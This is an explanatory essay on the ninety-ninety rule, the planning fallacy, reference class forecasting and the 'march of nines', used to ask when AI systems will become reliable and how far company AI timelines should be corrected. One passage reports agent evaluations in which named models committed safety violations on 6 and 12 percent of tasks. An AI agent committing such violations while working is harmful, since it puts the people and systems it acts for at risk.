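# The ninety-ninety rule and late software projects as evidence about when AI becomes reliable

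## What the rule says and the three claims it is used to make

The ninety-ninety rule is a programmers' joke about late software: the first 90 percent of the code takes the first 90 percent of the time, and the last 10 percent takes the other 90 percent. Software engineers repeat it as a warning about schedules. People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) now use it too, usually to argue that systems that impress in demonstrations will take much longer to become reliable than their makers expect. For instance, the Substack writer sfrancisatx, in *We are terrible at estimating progress with AI*, discusses the rule and Hofstadter's law before turning to AI projects. Hofstadter's law says that a task always takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law.

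The joke conflates a claim about forecasts, one about effort and one about reliability. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others, and much of the argument about when AI will become reliable depends on distinguishing them.

### Where the saying comes from

In February 1985, Jon Bentley of Bell Laboratories asked readers of "Programming Pearls", his column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, for advice short enough to fit on a bumper sticker. He printed the replies that September as *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science* (1985). It lists the ninety-ninety rule under the heading "Managing Software", with the title "Rule of Credibility", and credits it to Tom Cargill, also of Bell Labs.

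The attribution is uncertain, because Bentley explained that he usually named whoever had sent a rule in, even when the sender had it from someone else. The saying may also be older than the column. A list of joke laws, *Murphy's laws and corollaries*, is dated August 18, 1979 and bears the name of Don Woods. It includes a "Ninety-ninety Rule of Project Schedules" that is about tasks in general rather than code. The surviving web version dates from 1995 and has later additions, so the 1979 date is weak evidence. The name "ninety-ninety rule" is the one that caught on. *Ninety-Ninety Rule*, an entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, notes that Bentley's title never did. The entry also includes a maxim it attributes to the British computing pioneer Douglas Hartree, that the time left until a project's completion tends to become constant.

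The observation itself predates 1985. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks (1975) complained that coding is reported as "90% finished" for half of the total coding time.

Bentley told readers to be skeptical of all these slogans because some contradict each other, and he did not offer any of them as findings. Al Schapira, for example, contributed both "Always do the hard part first" and "Always do the easy part first", each with a plausible reason. Another rule was that a certain kind of testing cuts test time in half, and Bentley remarked that the point would hold even if the true figure were 30 or 70 percent. He also asked readers to work out which rules are always true and which sometimes mislead. Cargill's 90 percent figures deserve the same skepticism, since nobody measured anything to get them.

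### The arithmetic

For example, a program might be planned to take 100 days. The first 90 percent of the code takes 90 days, as planned. The last 10 percent, planned for 10 days, takes another 90, so the project ends on day 180. Its overrun, the extra time as a share of the estimate, is 80 percent. The last tenth of the code takes half the total time, and progress slows from 1 percent of the code a day to about 0.11 percent, a ninth of the earlier rate.

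The pace of the first 90 days gives no warning of the delay. On day 90, a manager who counts lines of code sees a project exactly on schedule and, by extrapolating, expects it to finish on day 100. On day 100, the program is about 91 percent written and 80 days of work remain.

The size of the overrun depends on how much the work slows down. Suppose the last share *s* of the code goes *k* times more slowly than the rest, and the plan assumed the faster speed throughout. The project then takes (1 − *s*) + *ks* times as long as planned. If *s* = 0.1, it takes 1.8 times as long when *k* = 9 and 1.2 times as long when *k* = 3.

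Some readers think the 180 percent total is a misprint. On Wikipedia's *Talk:Ninety–ninety rule*, editors record that in June 2005 somebody "corrected" the quotation so that the first 90 percent of the code took 10 percent of the time. This changes the rule's meaning. The last 10 percent of the code is still slow, but the times now add up to 100 percent, so a planner who knew about the split would finish on time.

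### The forecast claim: schedules are too short

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) observed that people underestimate how long their own task will take even when they know that similar tasks ran late. They called this the planning fallacy. Their examples were scientists, writers, and engineers who estimate repair times for power stations. They thought wishful thinking explained only part of the fallacy, because people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

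Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that planners reason from the parts of the plan. A building goes up on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather stays good. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. With illustrative figures of ten independent mishaps at 5 percent each, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, so the plan fails about four times in ten. Adding some slack seldom fixes this, they argue, because the padded estimate stays too close to the original.

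Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long similar projects usually last. Those past projects are a reference class, and a forecast based on their record, without regard to the details of the current case, is an outside view. Kahneman and Tversky used the older term "external approach." *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) attributes over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which ties predictions to plans and scenarios. If a team plans for 100 days and its earlier projects typically overran by 80 percent, its outside-view forecast would be 180 days. Kahneman later said in McKinsey Quarterly that the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies if the reference class is properly chosen.

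A project can show the planning fallacy without slowing down toward the end. One that runs late by the same proportion every week is as good an example as the one Cargill describes.

### The effort claim: the end is slower than the beginning

Two other slogans in Bentley's column, unlike the ninety-ninety rule, suggest why the last stretch might drag. Mary Shaw of Carnegie-Mellon University held that less than 10 percent of a program's code serves its ostensible purpose, while the rest checks data, handles input and output and does other housekeeping. A demonstration can skip much of that housekeeping. Larry Bernstein of Bell Communications Research estimated that finding and fixing a bug takes three times as much effort in system test as it takes the original developer, and ten times as much once the program is in use as in system test, or 30 times the developer's effort.

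Brooks blamed testing, which he thought was usually the most mis-scheduled part of programming because optimistic programmers expect fewer bugs than they get. His rule of thumb gave a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to coding, and the remaining half to the work after the code is written. A team that follows this rule has a slow final stage but may still deliver on time, because the schedule allows for it.

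A rival explanation for the long tail is that programmers keep working at the same speed but have more to do than they expected. Modern Analyst points out that a programmer who reports being 90 percent done may have finished 90 percent of the tasks that came to mind at the start, and then discover that the job contains many more. The difference matters to a forecaster because experience with a similar product should reduce the number of forgotten tasks but may help less with bugs that are hard to find.

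### The reliability claim: working usually is far from working almost always

Here, "90 percent" refers to the share of attempts that succeed, no longer to the share of the code that has been written. A fully written program can still fail on 10 percent of attempts.

Engineers count reliability in nines. Success rates of 90, 99 and 99.9 percent are one, two and three nines, and each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Out of 10,000 requests, a system with one nine fails on 1,000, a system with two on 100, and a system with three on 10. *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, on the software blog Codemanship, describes how people see a technology reach 90 percent reliability in some number of years and wrongly suppose that the remaining 10 percent will take a tenth as long again. Going from 90 to 99 percent adds only 9 points to the success rate, but it requires a tenfold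 cut in failures. This doesn't establish how much work each added nine takes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "march of nines" is the claim that every one takes the same amount.

A success rate also does not show whether failures are predictable. Two AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) might each succeed nine times in ten. If one always fails on the same kind of task, its users learn to do those tasks themselves, but if the other fails at random, somebody has to check everything it does. Rabanser and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore test agents for consistency, predictability and robustness as well as accuracy. Their main result, as arachnemag summarises it in *AI's Reliability Gap*, is that reliability trails accuracy by a large margin and on some of the finer measures does not improve at all as models advance.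 The same essay reports medium- to high-severity safety violations on 6 percent of tasks for GPT 5.5 and 12 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, which puts both models, since replaced by their makers, at roughly one nine. An agent can show a gap between accuracy and reliability whether or not its makers delivered it on time.

### How the claims come apart

Suppose that a company orders a program to read invoices and can tolerate one misread invoice in 1,000. Three teams build one.

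| Team | Planned | Actual | Days spent on the last tenth of the code | Misread invoices at delivery | Claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 days | 180 days | 18 | 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
| B | 180 days | 180 days | 90 | 1 in 10,000 | Effort |
| C | 100 days | 100 days | 10 | 1 in 10 | Reliability |

Team A worked at an even pace and delivered a better program than the company needs, but was 80 days late. Team B spent half its time on a tenth of the code, as in Cargill's joke, but had expected to. Team C worked at an even pace and finished on time, but its program needs two more nines of reliability to be usable.

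Whether team C was late depends on the completion criterion, the stated, checkable condition under which the work counts as finished. If the contract required a program that runs on the sample invoices, team C finished on day 100. If it required fewer than one error in 1,000 invoices that the program had not processed before, team C is late and getting later, and its reliability problem has become an overrun. Brooks wanted milestones of "knife-edge sharpness" for a similar reason, because vague ones let programmers deceive themselves about their progress. A prediction that AI will "do" some job by a given year can likewise be right by one criterion and wrong by another if it doesn't specify a failure rate.

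Even a precise criterion can miss things. Bentley describes how Vic Vyssotsky spent a week in the early 1960s speeding up one routine in a Fortran compiler, a program that translates code for the machine, and introduced a bug. The bug stayed hidden for two years because the compiler had not called the routine in more than 100,000 compilations. The compiler would have passed almost any test of ordinary use.

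### From late projects to dependable AI

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robots for the research institute Epoch AI, warn that a task that looks solved in a demonstration may be brittle in deployment. The demo-to-product gap is the time and work between a system's first convincing demonstration and its dependable use by customers. Forecasters of reliable AI want to know how long this gap is, but records of late software measure how far projects ran past a planned date. Anyone who applies a number from those records to AI is using evidence for the forecast claim to support a conclusion about reliability, and needs a reason to put software projects and AI systems in the same reference class.

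Kahneman and Tversky described a similar difficulty with novel products, which are hard to place in a class because they differ too much to compare. They suggested comparing percentage overruns instead of absolute costs, since an overrun reflects how realistic the planning was, and planners in very different technologies share the same weaknesses. This method works for AI only where somebody has published both a date and a completion criterion. Kahneman and Tversky also identified forecasts for which hardly any relevant record exists, such as when someone will find an effective cure for leukemia. Dependable AI might belong with late software projects or with the leukemia cure, so it is unclear whether the record of late projects is evidence at all about when AI systems will become dependable.

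## The view that AI dates should be corrected by the record of past projects

The record of late projects is easiest to apply to a date that an AI company sets for its own work. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI announced a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 29 months away. Outsiders can't inspect the plan behind that date, but supporters of the outside view think they don't need to. They would lengthen the 29 months by the same proportion that other ambitious projects overran.

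*Planning Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tells planners to accept the outside view's estimate, even though it sounds hideously long, if the work broadly resembles earlier projects.

The argument holds only if the people who set dates err mostly in one direction and have not already corrected for it. If projects finished early as often as late, the record would be no reason to move a date either way. An outsider who adds a delay to a date that already includes the correction would count it twice.

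### Why planners don't correct themselves

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on intuitive prediction treats planners' neglect of past projects as one example of a wider habit of predicting from the details of a case rather than from the record of similar cases. A publisher forecasting a novel's sales, for example, may know how many copies such novels usually sell, but tends to rely on what they know about its plot and author, even when that information is scanty and unreliable.

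Kahneman and Tversky's correction combines a forecaster's hunch with the record of similar cases. Suppose a publisher's hunch is that a book will sell 12,000 copies, and similar books average 4,000. The hunch's weight depends on how well the publisher's past hunches predicted sales. If the publisher picks the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 percent of the time, a rough index of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. A publisher with no skill should forecast 4,000 for every such book.

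A forecaster's confidence is a poor guide to whether the forecast needs correcting. Kahneman and Tversky reviewed studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the true value. The value typically fell outside the range more than a quarter of the time, and urging people to widen their ranges helped little. Weather forecasters were an exception, probably because they often make the same kind of forecast and soon see the result. An AI company that sets a major research target every few years gets much less practice.

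Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures. Their theory gives a reason to try the outside view, but evidence that it improves forecasts has to come from elsewhere.

### The curriculum committee

The best-known illustration comes from Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. In 1976, Kahneman was leading a team writing a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, the team had an outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He asked everyone to write down privately how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

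Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, to think of other teams that had reached the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent of them had never finished. He couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten, and he rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, though most members had expected to need only two. By then the education ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the textbook.

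Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke and says that it shouldn't count as evidence for the outside view. But the story does illustrate how an expert can know the record and not use it. Fox's own written estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, and he connected the record to their project only when Kahneman asked him about other teams.

Kahneman also explains why extrapolating from the first year failed. The early chapters were easier than the later ones, and the team was probably at its most committed then. Divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies later stopped work for long periods. The later chapters' greater difficulty resembles Cargill's joke, but the stoppages could have come at any stage.

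Fox's range of seven to ten years covers only the teams that finished. If a forecaster corrects an AI date with a multiplier based only on completed projects, the resulting date assumes that the project succeeds. The forecaster needs a separate estimate of the chance that it never does.

### Experiments on students

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on psychology students in five studies. In the first, 37 students finishing an honors thesis each gave a best estimate of when they would submit it. The average estimate was 33.9 days, but the average actual time was 55.5 days, 64 percent longer. Only 30 percent of the students submitted by the date they had estimated. The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

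The students also predicted how long they would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished within the time they had predicted.

The estimates were still informative. Students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual days. This is a reason to adjust a planner's date instead of throwing it away.

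Theses are unusual, so Buehler and colleagues repeated the test with tasks that students meant to finish within a week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. Students predicted that school tasks would take 5.8 days on average, but they took 10.7. Other tasks took 9.2 days instead of the predicted 5.0, so both kinds overran by 84 percent. On average the students were 74 percent sure of their dates for the school tasks, but met them 37 percent of the time. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the others, which makes it less likely that students predicted early dates only to look good.

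In the next study, students thought aloud as they predicted when they would finish a school project. About 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3 percent were about possible obstacles and 7 percent were about past projects. The projects took 7.1 days against a predicted 6.0, a much smaller overrun than before. People took longer than they predicted in all of these studies, but the size of the overrun varied.

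If planners simply forget the past, reminding them should help. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. One group predicted their finishing time without any prompt. A second group first described how close to the deadline they usually finished such assignments. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and wrote a plausible story, based on their experience, of how that could happen.

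Another 123 students acted as observers. Each saw one unprompted student's deadline and predicted finish time, along with that student's plans, memories of past assignments, or both, and then predicted when the student would finish.

| Who made the prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Tasks finished by the predicted time | Average error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students without a prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
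| Students who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Students who recalled them and linked them to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |
| Observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 68% | 2.7 days |

Recalling the past didn't remove the bias. These students had just said that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but still predicted that they would finish this task much sooner. Linking the past to the present task did remove the bias, but the predictions were no more accurate. The average error stayed at about two days because the students' predicted dates were now too late about as often as too early.

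This limits how much the outside view can help. If someone applied the right multiplier to a hundred dates that companies had set for themselves, the corrected dates would no longer be too early on average, but any particular date might still be as far off as before.

This experiment has two further problems as support for the outside view. Buehler and colleagues couldn't rule out that the effect came entirely from imagining a gloomier scenario, not from recalling the past. The record that a forecaster remembers may also be wrong. Had students with a two-week deadline followed their memories literally, they would have predicted finishing on about day 13, but they finished after 9.1 days on average.

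### Whether large projects are worse

Building an automated AI researcher is a much bigger project than writing a thesis. Many studies have found that people overestimate how long small tasks take and underestimate how long large ones take. If that is right, a multiplier based on small projects would be too low for OpenAI's project.

*From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012), a review of research on time predictions, argues that this pattern can partly be a statistical artifact of random error. Suppose ten programmers each do the same job and each predicts 10 hours. By chance, five take 8 hours and five take 12. A researcher who sorts the jobs by how long they took will find that people overestimated the "small" jobs and underestimated the "large" ones, even though the jobs were identical and the predictions were right on average. The size of a project like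 OpenAI's is therefore a weaker reason for a bigger multiplier than it first appears.

The same review found that underestimates outnumbered overestimates in studies from engineering and management, but not in studies from psychology, which is evidence against the view that optimism about time is universal. This isn't a serious problem for correcting AI dates, since a company's research target looks more like an engineering project than a laboratory task. But Buehler's results with students are less typical of psychology than their fame suggests.

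Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also complain that many studies fail to distinguish hours of work from delivery dates. The computer tutorial, for example, took an hour of work, but students missed their dates by days. OpenAI's target is a delivery date, so a record of how far projects exceeded their planned hours can't be applied to it directly. A company might use twice the planned labor and still deliver on time by hiring more people.

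Predicted dates can be too early for reasons other than optimism. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) also discuss selection and deception in *Time Predictions*. As an example of selection, suppose five companies each make an honest but uncertain forecast, and newspapers report only the earliest. The published date will usually be too early even if the five forecasts are right on average. As for deception, Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of government projects may distort their estimates to win approval.

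Probably the strongest point in favor of the outside view is that a forecaster who corrects a date from the record doesn't need to know whether wishful thinking, selection or salesmanship made it too early, as long as the same causes affected the earlier projects. Those causes can persist. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that no cost prediction for any Olympic Games had been too high, with average overruns of 252 percent for the Summer Games and 135 percent for the Winter Games.

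### Reference class forecasting, step by step

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed these ideas into a procedure called reference class forecasting. His paper *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association, which in 2005 encouraged planners to use the method alongside traditional ones, particularly for non-routine projects. According to Collins, in *The outside view*, planners have used it for the Edinburgh Tram and London's Crossrail.

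The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the new one. A broad class gives more data, but its members may have little in common with the project at hand.
2. Divide each project's actual duration by its estimated duration, and sort the results. A ratio of 1.8 means an overrun of 80 percent.
3. Decide how large a risk of running late is acceptable, and read off the multiplier that leaves that risk. The amount that this adds to the estimate is called the uplift.

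Suppose the ten projects in a class had ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.0. Half of them had ratios of 1.3 or less, so a planner who accepts an even chance of being late multiplies the estimate by 1.3. Eight had ratios of 1.8 or less, so a planner who accepts only a one-in-five chance multiplies it by 1.8. In general, a planner who accepts a probability *q* of being late multiplies by the smallest ratio that is at least as high as those of a share 1 − *q* or more of past projects.

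Some people use the average. strategy+business' *Looking Outside A Fresh Approach to Project Management* describes a study that applied the average outcomes of earlier ventures to a multibillion-dollar rail project and got a result very different from the official forecast, though the difference doesn't show which forecast was better. In the imaginary class, the average ratio is 1.67, well above the median, because one project took four times as long as planned. A forecaster who uses the average without saying so will look more pessimistic than one who uses the median, even with the same data.

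A range avoids some of this trouble. AcaWiki's *What we do and don't know about software development effort estimation*, a summary of an article on software estimates, recommends using past estimation errors to set a minimum and a maximum. Dropping the lowest and highest of the ten ratios leaves eight that run from 1.0 to 2.4. Applying these to OpenAI's target gives a range from March 2028 to August 2031.

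### Correcting the March 2028 date

Multiplying 29 months by 1.3 gives 37.7 months, or about December 2028. The ninety-ninety rule's factor of 1.8 gives 52.2 months, or about February 2030. Other classes of past projects move the date even later.

| Source of the multiplier | Multiplier | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own target | 1.0 | March 2028 |
| An overrun of 30 percent | 1.3 | December 2028 |
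| The students' theses | 1.64 | September 2029 |
| The ninety-ninety rule | 1.8 | February 2030 |
| The curriculum committee | 4 | June 2035 |

Nobody should forecast AI research from student theses or one textbook, but the table shows how much the date depends on the choice of reference class. Going from 1.3 to 1.8 alone moves it by 14 months. A section below covers the disputes over which class is right. Part of the disagreement may be about risk instead, since in the imaginary example 1.3 and 1.8 came from the same ten projects and differed only in how much risk the planner would accept.

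Another weakness of the ninety-ninety rule's multiplier is that it comes from a joke rather than a distribution of past overruns. Someone who uses it to predict that a project will be done by February 2030 therefore can't say whether the chance of that is 50% or 80%.

The correction also depends on what sort of date is being corrected. March 2028 is a target, and companies don't always expect to hit their targets. Buehler's thesis students estimated that they would take an average of 27.4 days if everything went as well as it possibly could, about half of the 55.5 days they took. If OpenAI set its date on the assumption that everything goes well, the multiplier based on the theses would be about 2.0 instead of 1.64.

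A defender of OpenAI's date could reply that the company has information that the class average doesn't reflect. Kahneman and Tversky's formula can account for this. Suppose that similar projects overrun by 80 percent on average, OpenAI expects no overrun, and the predictability is 0.6, as in the publishing example. The corrected overrun is 80 + 0.6 × (0 − 80) = 32 percent, which gives a corrected date of December 2028. But to justify the 0.6, a company would have to show that it has been able to tell in advance which of its projects would run far over. If it predicts no overrun every time, it has not shown this ability, and the corrected overrun remains 80 percent.

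The forecast can also be updated as time passes. In October 2026, 17 of the 29 months remained, and applying the multipliers to those 17 months gives August 2028 and May 2029, much earlier than before. This is legitimate only if the ratios describe how long projects took from a comparable stage, which is why Kahneman asked Fox about teams that had got as far as his own. A forecaster who took the ninety-ninety rule literally would not make this adjustment, because under that rule the project would look exactly on schedule until about December 2027. Good progress by October 2026 would therefore be no evidence against February 2030.

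### Whose forecasts need correcting

The planning fallacy concerns forecasts of one's own work. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the subject, lists studies that found people underestimated how long a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks would take. OpenAI is forecasting its own work when it gives a date for its own researcher, unlike an academic or a stranger on a forecasting site.

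The observers in Buehler's last study instead overestimated, predicting 8.5 days for work that took 6.8. About 48 percent of them mentioned the student's past record, compared with 2 percent of the students, and the observers were about four times as likely as the students to mention possible problems. Even the observers who saw only the student's plans predicted 8.0 days. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the students were working out how to do the task, while the observers were asking whether the student's prediction was credible.

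Correcting an observer's forecast as if it were a planner's makes the forecast worse. The unprompted students took about 1.24 times as long as they predicted. Multiplying the observers' forecast of 8.5 days by 1.24 gives 10.5 days, which is 3.7 days too late instead of 1.7.

I wouldn't conclude from this that outsiders are generally too pessimistic about AI. The observers were judging an hour-long assignment with a fixed deadline, and Buehler and colleagues expect observers to be too optimistic when people take longer than they usually do. The observers also weren't independent. Each had seen the student's prediction, and their forecasts tended to follow it.

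Outside forecasts of AI can depend on company dates in the same way. If a journalist repeats OpenAI's date of March 2028, any correction that applies to OpenAI's forecast applies to the journalist's too. An analyst who adds two years to that date for delays has already corrected it, so multiplying by 1.8 as well would correct for delays twice. A forecast extrapolated from measured trends in what AI systems can do may be far too early or far too late, but the record of teams missing their own deadlines is little evidence of which.

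## The roboticists' view that each further step in reliability costs as much as the last

The record of missed deadlines is mainly evidence about people who forecast their own work. Roboticists have another argument for expecting delay, which is about the work itself and so applies no matter who makes the forecast.

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving development at Tesla for five years, gave the best-known version of this view in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In about 2014, a friend at the driverless-car project now called Waymo took Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. Development took many more years, and he still doesn't consider it finished.

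Karpathy doesn't think every task has a large gap between demo and product. He thinks the gap is widest where failures do serious harm, as in driving or in software that companies run for real customers, where one mistake can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. The gap is smaller for most "vibe coding", in which people let an AI write a program for fun and hardly check the result.

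He explains the gap by the march of nines, in which "every single nine is the same amount of work." A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine. He recalled that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines, he wasn't sure which, in about five years.

That is 20 to 30 months per nine. At the same pace, a system with one nine would need 6.7 to 10 years to reach five. Karpathy also expects AI agents to need about a decade before they can work like an employee, but he didn't calculate this from the rate per nine. He told Patel that the problems seemed tractable but difficult, and that when he averaged out his experience, it felt like a decade. His years at Tesla shaped both figures, so they aren't independent.

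His recollection is weak evidence that each nine takes the same amount of work. If the first nine at Tesla had taken one year and the second four, he could still say that the team got through two in five years. He also didn't say whether he was counting failures per mile, per trip or per hour.

### The ninety-ninety rule as a special case

If every nine takes the same amount of work *w*, a product that needs *n* nines takes *nw*, and a demonstration with one nine takes 1/*n* of that. Half the work comes after the demonstration when *n* = 2, as in Cargill's joke, and four fifths when *n* = 5.

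A team might reach its first nine, or 90% reliability, in 90 days and have planned 100 days for the whole project because the demonstration looks nearly finished.

| Nines needed | Share of the work after the demonstration | Total time | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 180 days | 80% |
| 3 | 2/3 | 270 days | 170% |
| 4 | 3/4 | 360 days | 260% |
| 5 | 4/5 | 450 days | 350% |

If the march of nines is right, and each further nine of reliability takes as much work as the last, the ninety-ninety rule should be too optimistic for any product that needs more than two nines. The match between the two is only arithmetical, though, because Cargill's 90 percent was a share of the code rather than a level of reliability.

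Products differ widely in how many nines they need. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Some nuclear reactor protection systems, which act only when something else has gone wrong, need to work 9,999 times out of 10,000, according to *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000). The 1993 paper also notes that in surgery, even a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk to patients, because human surgeons fail fairly often.

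The number of nines also depends on the unit, so the same car can appear to have completed different shares of the work. If a driverless car's rides are ten miles long and it fails on one in ten, it has one nine per ride. It also fails once in 100 miles, so it has two nines per mile. If customers will accept one failure in 100,000 rides, or one in a million miles, the demonstration is 20 percent of the work counted by ride (one nine out of five) and 33 percent counted by mile (two out of six).

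The number of nines still missing is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the current failure rate to the acceptable one. Patel put the average human driver at one mistake every 400,000 miles, or about every seven years, so a car that makes a mistake every 40 miles is four nines short of that. This definition makes the number of missing nines a better basis for a forecast than the share of the work already done.

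### Rodney Brooks on working at scale

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (not the Fred Brooks who wrote about late software) thinks that bad predictions come from confusing processes that run at different speeds. His essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* gives a rough duration for three of them:

- A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
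- A well-engineered product takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption if it is software, and longer if it is hardware.
- A technology that reshapes the economy does so over more than 50 years of continuous use at scale.

Hype is Brooks's other time scale, and it moves much faster. In the middle of 2025 he saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses, but soon afterward nearly all the AI advertisements he saw there were about agents. Research also has fast periods. Brooks writes that once a technology works in the laboratory, improvements on the same idea can arrive about every six months, and people mistake that pace for the pace of the whole process.

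His software example is Linux, the free operating system begun in 1991. Within five years, every computer science graduate student had heard of it, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. For hardware, he describes hearing a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich, and riding in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012.

Much of this delay comes from building supply chains, providing customer support and persuading businesses to change how they work, rather than from adding nines of reliability. Brooks counts his 20 years to mass adoption from when the product is already solidly engineered, so they come on top of the gap between demo and product. On a recent ride, his Waymo dropped him somewhere other than his house, even after he had spent more than 20 minutes with customer support. A record of driving errors might not include that trip, even though it failed to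 get him home.

Brooks considers scaling a product up "orders of magnitude harder" than building an early version that pleases a few dozen customers. If he means effort, he disagrees with Karpathy. If scaling takes 100 times as much work as everything before it, the early version is about 1 percent of the total, compared with 20 percent for a demonstration that reaches the first of five nines, each requiring equal work. Brooks's durations, 10 to 20 years of research followed by 20 or more of adoption, are much less extreme and close to the half-and-half split of the ninety-ninety rule.

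Brooks doesn't measure effort, and he picked examples that took a long time. When a reader suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, he replied that people had made the same mistake about every technology he had described. A list of slow technologies can't show whether cycles are getting shorter, because it leaves out any that spread quickly.

### Why rare faults outlast common ones

Neither roboticist explains why later improvements take so much work. One explanation comes from research on software reliability, where engineers have long studied how a program's failure rate falls as they fix its faults.

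In their 1996 paper *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield start with a program that contains *N* faults. Each fault has its own rate *r*, the number of times per hour it would cause a failure if nobody fixed it. They assume that users keep using the program in the same way, that engineers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, and that a fix doesn't affect the other faults.

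The chance that a fault survives *T* hours of use without showing itself is e^(−*rT*). If it survives, it still causes *r* failures an hour. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after *T* hours is therefore

*r* × e^(−*rT*).

After 1,000 hours, a fault that shows up about once in 10 hours is almost certainly gone. One that shows up once in 100,000 hours is probably still there, but adds only about 0.00001 failures an hour. Faults between these extremes are expected to contribute the most. Setting the derivative to zero gives a maximum of 1/(e*T*) at *r* = 1/*T*, so after 1,000 hours the largest expected contribution is 0.00037 failures an hour, from a fault that shows up about once in 1,000 hours.

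No fault can contribute more than this, so *N* faults together can't contribute more than *N*/(e*T*). Cutting this limit tenfold takes ten times as much use. For a program that starts with 100 faults, the limit is 0.037 failures an hour after 1,000 hours of use, or one failure every 27 hours. After 10,000 hours, it is 0.0037, or one every 272 hours.

Unusually, the formula requires no failure data, only an estimate of how many faults the program has. It gives a worst case that a program can reach only if all its faults have the rate 1/*T*. Real programs should do better because their faults have different rates. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the worst case is too pessimistic by a factor of about four if the rates are spread evenly across five orders of magnitude.

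They checked the limit against several sets of records. In an experiment on programs with 31 known faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum. The only one far below the minimum came from a fault that an earlier fix had introduced. In telephone switches, the mean time to failure was sometimes more than ten times the minimum. They had to guess the number of faults in the switches and two other systems, assuming about 50 percent more than engineers had found, so those checks are weaker.

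Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing one of these faults barely changes the failure rate. A program with 1,000 such faults would fail from them about once every five years, and engineers might need centuries of running to find a tenth of them.

### What stays the same from one nine to the next

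"The same amount of work" could mean the same number of fixes or the same amount of use. Which of these stays constant from one step in reliability to the next depends on how the faults' rates are distributed.

Suppose first that a system has 100 equally likely faults, each showing up on average once in 1,000 hours of use, and that engineers fix each fault when it appears. The expected failure rate then falls tenfold, adding one nine of reliability, every 2,303 hours. Engineers fix about 90 faults during the first of those periods and about nine during the next. Each further nine therefore takes the same amount of use but fewer fixes, which makes progress much easier than Karpathy describes.

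His claim fits a program whose faults are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, so that as many show up once every 100 to 1,000 hours as once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Bishop and Bloomfield also work out this case. If each tenfold range of rates contains 2.3*k* faults (23 when *k* = 10), the failure rate after *T* hours is *k*/*T*.

| Total hours of use | Failures per hour | Fixes since the row above | Hours of use since the row above |
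|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 23 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 23 | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 23 | 90,000 |

Every nine takes 23 fixes, just as Karpathy says, but each takes ten times as much use as the one before.

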